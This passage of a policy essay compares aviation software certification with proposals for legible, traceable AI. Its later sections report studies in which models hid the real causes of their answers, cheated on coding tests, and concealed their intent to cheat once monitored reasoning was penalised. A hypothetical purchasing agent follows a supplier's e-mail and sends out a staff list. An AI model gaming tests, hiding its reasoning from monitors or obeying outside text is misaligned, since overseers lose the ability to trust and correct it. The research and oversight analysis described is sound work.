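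Two language models with similar training may well misread the same requirement in the same way, so a second model may not provide the independent check that Levels A and B require.

Whether the team has to qualify the model as a tool depends on who checks its output. EASA's September 2026 paper proposes that a tool may not need it if somebody fully and independently verifies what it produces. If a team relies on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a degree that matches the risk. The principle would work out roughly as follows:

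| What the model does | What people do | Qualification of the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts code | Review and test all of it | Probably unnecessary |
| Suggests trace links | Read both ends of every link and search for missing ones | Probably unnecessary |
| Reports which links look wrong | Read only those | Necessary |
| Reviews code in place of an engineer | Accept the result | Necessary, with the most evidence |

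The third use is probably the most attractive and the easiest to misjudge. Suppose a project has 10,000 links, 200 of them wrong, and the model finds 180. The other 20 are somewhere among more than 9,000 links that nobody now plans to read. ELISA's *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026), a set of workshop slides not specific to aviation, lists this kind of miss as a risk of language-model agents because it could hide an error in the requirements until late in development. The slides also note that the agents are non-deterministic, so the same question can get different answers. That makes them hard to qualify, since a test may not show how the tool will behave later. The slides conclude that the agents should not be deployed if their risk cannot be classified.

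The FAA is more hopeful. It suggests that language models trained on the industry's standards might write software, test it and trace its requirements more reliably than people do by hand, but warns that they can invent material. It ranks research on this as a high priority. But the roadmap contains no measurements, and published data on trace links or code from certified flight software are hard to find. The most useful measurement would be how many wrong links or faulty lines of code get past review by engineers who know that a model produced them.

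### Whether to change the rule or keep networks out

Manufacturers mostly want new rules that accept networks on different evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, argue that networks could help helicopter crews find casualties in bad conditions and avoid obstacles. They fear that separate American and European processes would make such systems too expensive to certify. The ACAS Xu simulations support part of this case, since a network can be at least as safe as the table it replaces. If regulators reject such a network because nobody can trace its weights, they may keep a safer system off the aircraft.

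Conventional Level A software has decades of service behind it, and its reviewers can look for functions that nobody requested. Networks have neither advantage yet, which is a reason to hold them to the traceability rule even though nobody has measured how much the rule helps ordinary software. EASA gives limited experience and the lack of accepted methods as its reasons for excluding Levels A and B. The joint committee's slides likewise describe the Level C ceiling as a guard against uncertainties about a new technology.

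The FAA is studying a compromise in which a neural network does the work while a simple conventional program checks its output and takes over if the output becomes dangerous. Engineers could trace all of the checking program. By the formula Rushby used for monitors, if a network gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, its monitor can have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being imperfect if the system is to meet the Level A limit. That is a tenth of the chance he guessed for existing flight software, though a monitor can be much simpler.

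The FAA asks why this design doesn't use the backup all the time if the backup can guarantee safety. For collision avoidance, the answer might be that a simple rule such as "turn away from any aircraft within five miles" is safe but would disrupt too many flights. For the runway detector, a monitor needs another way to locate the runway, perhaps satellite navigation and a stored map. Without an independent source, the monitor can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

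EASA's latest concept paper may loosen the limits a little. According to mefby, it proposes lowering the required assurance level by one step for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never at Level A, which covers the most catastrophic failures. A Level B function might then qualify at Level C, the highest level that the draft industry standard covers.

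## 2020 to 2026: the two rules as precedents for requiring legible AI

Aviation regulators had to decide what to do about neural networks because manufacturers wanted to install them in aircraft. Others have asked whether AI outside aviation needs a rule like DO-178, but they seldom mention Ada.

Will Hunt, then a researcher at Georgetown University, summarised his study of the subject in Fortune (2020). He found aviation's safety rules "deeply incompatible" with AI, because certification involves considering every possible input and output, while many AI models react differently to tiny changes in the input. But he did not want regulators to step aside, because he thought the lack of suitable rules was holding firms back. NATS, which runs air traffic control in Britain, was working on a program to detect when an aircraft had left the runway, so that controllers would not have to watch for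 it. Andy Taylor, who led the project, told Hunt there was no requirement he could show he was meeting. Aircraft makers were also reluctant to invest in products that later rules might exclude.

Hunt's argument supports a settled rule, but not necessarily one about legibility. A standard based only on testing would have helped Taylor just as much.

In February 2020, 23 years after it dropped the Ada rule, the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI. *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* lists them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reproduces the wording. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand the technology and how developers built it, and that outsiders can audit the methods, data sources and documentation. The Department had once handled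 these two requirements separately, with Ada for readable code and standard 2167A for records. But a principle alone doesn't specify what a contractor must submit or when a contracting officer can reject it.

Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) compares how AI principles and policy documents around the world use the word "traceability". Kroll defines it more broadly than engineers do, as connecting records of how people built a system and what it did to the goals of those who govern it, in a way that explains why the system behaves as it does. The paper then identifies gaps between these requirements and the available tools.

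Later writers have mostly borrowed aviation's documentation requirements. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on liability frameworks for aviation software, nuclear energy, cybersecurity and healthcare to propose safety documentation for the most capable AI systems. The documentation would let outsiders verify a developer's claims and determine who is liable for harm.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI statistically, takes DO-178 as proof that regulators can set verifiable numerical targets for complex systems, such as one failure in a billion hours. DO-178 doesn't prove this, since nobody has shown that software meeting its objectives achieves that rate. The paper also claims that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. This is defensible only if "failure" excludes cases where the software did what its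 requirements stated, as on the 737 MAX.

Others prefer the safety case, a written argument for a system's safety, which the DO-178C committee had decided not to require. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces it to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and reports a growing body of work on applying it to the most capable AI systems. It appeals because developers can argue from whatever evidence exists and don't need a list of objectives written for another kind of software. In 2020 Hunt had seen this freedom as a burden, because without standards each firm would have to build its safety case from scratch.

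Aviation's software rules may not be the right part of aviation for AI to copy. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) recommends aviation's reporting system instead. Anyone who works in aviation can report a problem anonymously and without punishment, and analysts pool the reports with other data to look for warning signs before an accident. This fits Rushby's list of other reasons why flying might be safe.

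### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include tools for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that acts as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Suppose a firm sells a program that scores job applicants out of 100, and one applicant gets 62. The Act's main requirements would produce records like these:

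| Provision | What it requires | Invented record for the hiring program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Technical documentation, including the general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them | "A neural network, trained to predict which recruits stay for two years" |
| Article 12 | Automatic logs of events | "3 March, 10:14, application 881, score 62" |
| Article 13 | Enough transparency for the user to interpret the output, with instructions | "Scores are less reliable for people with career breaks" |

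An employer with all three records knows a lot about the program but still can't tell why an applicant scored 62 instead of 70.

Annex IV comes closest to what Holloway and Graydon found missing from DO-178C, because it requires reasons. The European Commission's *Annex 4* includes the assumptions behind the design and what the system is meant to optimise. If the firm trained its network to predict who stays for two years, a reviewer could object that this penalises people whose previous employers treated them badly. The documentation therefore helps a reviewer check the requirement, but not an individual score.

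The logging rule requires systems to record events, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must allow "a level of traceability" suited to the system's purpose, which leaves a lot to judgement. The Act sets a specific minimum only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a machine-learning conference paper, argues that ordinary system logs are not enough, and attributes many serious failures to confusion over who is responsible and to poor oversight. A log can show that an officer confirmed a face match, but not whether the officer compared the two photographs.

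*Article 13* of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring legibility. It requires enough transparency for the people who use a system to interpret its output. But the instructions have to describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so a system without such features can apparently still comply. *Recital 72* goes further and says designers should enable users to understand how the system works. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law and do not create duties by themselves, but a strict regulator could cite this one to ask for more than records.

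Much depends on standards that are mostly unfinished. The Act presumes that a system complies if it conforms to a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU then officially publishes. DO-178 has a similar role. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date, records that the Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The *Transparency guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight as still in development.

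The delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules. Hiring, credit and similar systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. The postponement did not weaken the core requirements, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had to keep technical documentation since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

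American AI rules come mostly from states and cities, and they also require documents or measurements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, and to report serious safety incidents. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits before passing the act.

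New York City requires audits of software that helps employers choose staff. Suppose a hiring program passes 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women. The auditor divides 30 by 40 and reports a ratio of 0.75 for women. The employer has to publish the ratio, though the law sets no minimum. An auditor can do this without knowing how the program works, so the rule is easy to apply to any model, but the ratio gives an individual applicant no information about her own score.

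### The three rules side by side

A rule requiring AI systems to be legible would go further than these laws. The table compares this hypothetical rule with the Ada mandate and DO-178.

| | Ada rule | DO-178 | Legible-AI rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has leverage | One large customer | Regulators who approve every airliner | Regulators of large markets, and governments as customers |
| Who pays for tools | The Defense Department at first, later each project | Manufacturers and their suppliers | Undecided, probably developers |
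| How exceptions work | Waivers from senior officials | Another method that meets the same intent, or fewer objectives at lower levels | Undecided; the EU Act exempts by use and date |
| How fast the field moves | New processors came out before their Ada compilers | New generations of airliner 10 to 20 years apart | Several new models a year |
| Whether anyone can check compliance | A compiler, for most language rules | Trained reviewers, who sometimes disagree | Partly, for records; poorly, for reasoning |
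| Whether a readable form works as well | Yes, once compilers matured | Yes, ordinary source code | Sometimes for simple data, not yet for large models |

Regulators enforcing a legible-AI rule would have less leverage than the FAA has, though more than the Defense Department had with Ada. An airliner maker can hardly avoid seeking approval in the United States or Europe, but an AI developer can release a product elsewhere first or leave out the regulated feature in Europe. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, in which case there may be no sale to attach conditions to. A government could still set terms for its own purchases, as the Defense Department did, but its orders matter less to a firm with millions of other customers than they did to a maker of fighter aircraft.

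The cost of record-keeping alone is substantial but bearable. In a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Powers and Stubbs (1993) put the Defense Department's spending on requirements traceability at about 4 percent of the life-cycle cost of large systems. For a system that costs $1 billion over its life, that is $40 million. They also found that the usefulness of the results varied considerably, because the Department's standards didn't specify clearly what to record. The AI Act's requirement for a "level of traceability" could lead to the same problem.

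Tools for looking inside neural networks would cost more, and many of their developers work for the companies that a rule would cover. A regulator might then depend on a company's own tools to inspect that company. Something similar happened with Ada when compiler vendors took over the testing of their own products.

Exceptions badly damaged the Ada rule, since managers avoided asking for waivers even though officials usually granted them. The AI Act avoids individual waivers by sorting systems by use, which is closer to DO-178's levels. But it has an exemption similar to Ada's exemption for old software. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, with a separate rule for systems meant for public authorities. A firm that launches its hiring software in November 2027 would have a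 reason to avoid a redesign, or to describe one as minor. The Defense Department at least set a threshold for a major upgrade, one-third of the software, though projects found it hard to apply.

European standards bodies have taken more than three years to produce one standard, which is still less than the almost seven years DO-178C took. During those years, aviation could keep using DO-178B, which had been written for much the same kind of software. There is no earlier version for AI developers to use in the meantime. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a related mismatch within projects, where machine-learning teams retrain repeatedly as new data arrive but aviation's process moves through fixed phases, each with its own documents. If a team retrained a network every week, it would also have to recheck the evidence every week.

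To check a record, an inspector first has to know which system it describes. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) begins with a case in which this was impossible. A software team approved the release of an AI system based on fourteen test records, but the field for identifying the tested system was empty in all of them. The team's own checks did not catch this.

Azarang then examined the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software and AI systems. He checked whether they record a fingerprint, a number calculated from the content itself that changes if even one word changes. None of the 47 records such a fingerprint by default for everything that shapes an AI system's behaviour, such as the model version, instructions and tools. Of the 27 platforms that run models and agents, 16 record version numbers by default. But somebody could change an instruction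 from "order up to 200" to "order up to 2,000" and forget to change the version number, and the old test results would still appear to apply.

The survey is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it covers what the platforms' documentation describes, not what every customer has set up. But the missing feature is quite feasible, since software teams already fingerprint ordinary program files. Inspectors could check compliance with a rule requiring it almost as mechanically as a compiler checks types.

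### Is there a readable form that works as well?

People can read the source code of conventional software, and by 1996 programmers lost little by writing it in Ada, but a neural network has no readable source code to improve.

The most obvious substitute is the reasoning that many recent models write out in ordinary language before answering. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested how well this text explains the answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model changed its answer to A, the hint had presumably caused the change. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 only 39 percent, so a reviewer who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed the real cause.

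Other evidence from the same year is more encouraging. Researchers at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model, used to detect the cheating, caught 95 percent of cases when it could read the first model's reasoning and 60 percent when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers also penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it often went on cheating and stopped writing about it.

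The research group METR repeated the hint experiment with hints that a model could use only by working something out. The written reasoning then almost always showed the model using the hint. The complexity of the hints probably explains why the earlier results differed. A model can use a hint like "the professor says A" without writing anything, but it needs the text as working space for a long calculation. So the text is most informative about complicated behaviour, which is also where an inspector would want it most. This may not last, because developers could train models to reason in shorthand or without text.

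In December 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and that a smaller model could often match a larger one by reasoning for longer. A company could therefore use a smaller model with longer reasoning to make its AI easier to monitor, but it would pay for more computing with every answer.

Readable explanations can also mislead. An MIT AeroAstro article on what medical AI could learn from aviation describes a debate over how much a model should explain before users start to follow it blindly. A doctor may trust a wrong diagnosis more if it comes with a well-written explanation. The article compares this with the 1970s, when pilots had trouble keeping track of what their new automation was doing.

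Developers can also try to build a network that is readable from the start. In November 2025 OpenAI researchers described small language models with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They could then pick out the few connections that handle a simple job, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. They estimate that such a model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one of the same ability. Early Ada compilers were also slow, but by a much smaller factor.

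For simpler data the penalty can be small or absent. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, such as income and missed payments, a model simple enough to read often predicts about as well as a complex one. Many uses that the AI Act calls high-risk, such as credit scoring, involve this kind of data, so a legibility requirement would be easier to defend there than for a chatbot. The simple model can still be less accurate, as the decision tree tried for ACAS Xu was.

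Aviation researchers have not settled on a single replacement for reading the code. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a review finding that proofs, monitors that watch a running system, and limits built into its design each meet only some of the certification objectives.

### If every action had to link to an instruction

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, accepts that nobody can trace a neural network's behaviour to requirements as aviation does with code. He suggests instead applying aviation's discipline to the documents that govern an AI system, such as the standing instructions for an agent (an AI system that can take actions like sending messages or changing files). These instructions are ordinary text, so a reviewer can check whether they define success, limit what the agent may do and state when somebody must review them.

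Zietsman used AI models to score 34 such files on a seven-criterion scale he designed himself. None included a review date, and 32 scored below 3.5 out of 7. He admits that finding a gap with his own scale doesn't validate the scale. The missing review dates are the most convincing result because readers can check the files for them.

Under DO-178C, code that traces to no requirement is a finding, meaning a defect that the team has to resolve, even if the code works. The same idea could apply to what an agent does. As an illustration only, imagine a rule that every action must link to an instruction, and that any action without a link is a finding. A hospital gives its purchasing agent three instructions:

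- P1: keep at least 200 bags of saline in stock.
- P2: buy only from approved suppliers.
- P3: tell the pharmacist if a delivery is late.

Part of the agent's log might look like this:

| Action | Link |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Read the stock level (140 bags) | P1 |
| 2. Ask two approved suppliers for prices | P1, P2 |
| 3. Order 60 bags | P1, P2 |
| 4. Send a supplier the hospital's staff list | None |
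| 5. Order 60 bags | P1, P2 |

Action 4 is a finding because no instruction from the hospital covers it. An investigator might discover that the supplier had asked for the list in an e-mail. The rule flags this action as coverage measurement flagged the `Workshop_Mode` line in the thrust reverser, and a simple program could apply it to every log.

The comparison fails in several ways. Testers find the stray line of code before the aircraft flies, but the hospital learns about action 4 after the supplier has the list. The hospital could have a program check each link before the agent acts, but this would slow the agent down and work only if the links were accurate. An agent that writes its own links could have linked action 4 to P1, on the grounds that a good relationship with a supplier helps to keep saline in stock. Many engineers in the FAA's 1990s survey had similarly linked derived requirements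 to vaguely related ones.

Action 5 is also wrong, although its links are correct. The stock still stood at 140 because the first order had not arrived, so the agent ordered again. Azarang distinguishes traceability, which shows how records are related, from justifiability, meaning whether the evidence at the time permitted the step. A check for justifiability would have to compare the stock figure with the orders already placed. Somebody has to think of that check in advance, much as somebody has to write a missing requirement.

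P3 has no action linked to it. In a trace matrix for code, that would mean somebody forgot to write something, but in an agent's log it may only mean that no delivery was late. The log covers only situations that have come up, so it can't show what the agent would do if a delivery were late.

The link also has to record who gave the instruction. Azarang quotes a principle from NIST, the US standards agency, that people should be able to trace an action to the entity "on whose behalf" someone takes it. An agent receives both a supplier's e-mail and the hospital's instructions as text, and may treat both as orders. If the link didn't record the source, action 4 could be linked to the supplier's request and would no longer show up as a finding.

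Volume is another problem, because a flight program has a fixed number of lines while agents produce new actions all day. If a hospital group ran 50 agents that each took 1,000 actions a day, and 1 percent of those actions had no link to an instruction, staff would have to examine 500 findings daily. At five minutes each, that is about 42 hours of work. The group would soon write a broad instruction such as "do whatever is needed to run the purchasing system", which would clear most of the findings and defeat the rule. It would be more practical to cover only actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and messages to outsiders.

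### The arguments over a mandate

The best argument for a mandate is the same as for requiring traceability in any software. Sellers won't keep enough evidence unless they are required to, and the people who most need it, such as accident victims, are often not their customers. With AI, some of that evidence also can't be recreated later. If the developer didn't record the training data at the time, an investigator five years later can't examine it. Toyota's case showed how much effort it takes to inspect software after a crash, even when the source code still exists.

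*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) applies this argument to defence. It accuses AI developers of replacing established safety methods with vague terms of their own so that the military will adopt their products sooner. It warns of a race to the bottom and argues that large general-purpose models in weapons and other critical systems must meet the same assurance frameworks as everything else.

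The reply is that those frameworks don't fit a trained network. Requiring a large model to meet DO-178's objectives at Level A would ban it in practice. A ban may well be right for a weapon, and European aviation regulators have excluded networks from the two highest levels for now. But supporters of such a requirement should argue for a ban openly and acknowledge that it might keep out systems safer than the ones they would replace. The reply is weaker against a mandate for records alone, since developers can record their data, versions and tests even if no one can read the network.

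The main argument against requiring legibility is that no faithful account of a large model exists yet, so developers would have to supply reasoning that looks readable but may not be faithful. Medical-device makers have already filed poor traceability records with a regulator, but a mandate for AI could do more harm than a poor filing. A model's written reasoning is one of the few readable things about it. If regulators punished firms for alarming passages in that reasoning, firms would train the passages away, and the OpenAI experiment suggests that the behaviour could remain after the evidence disappeared.

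Supporters can reply that a rule could require developers to keep the reasoning text, show it to inspectors and never use it to reward or penalise the model in training, without judging what the text says. Airlines learn about problems because the people who report them don't face punishment, and a model's reasoning likewise seems to stay informative only while nobody trains against it. An inspector would still need to confirm that the developer hadn't used the reasoning in this way, and the finished model might not show it. The evidence would be in the developer's training records, so even this rule would depend on somebody having kept them.
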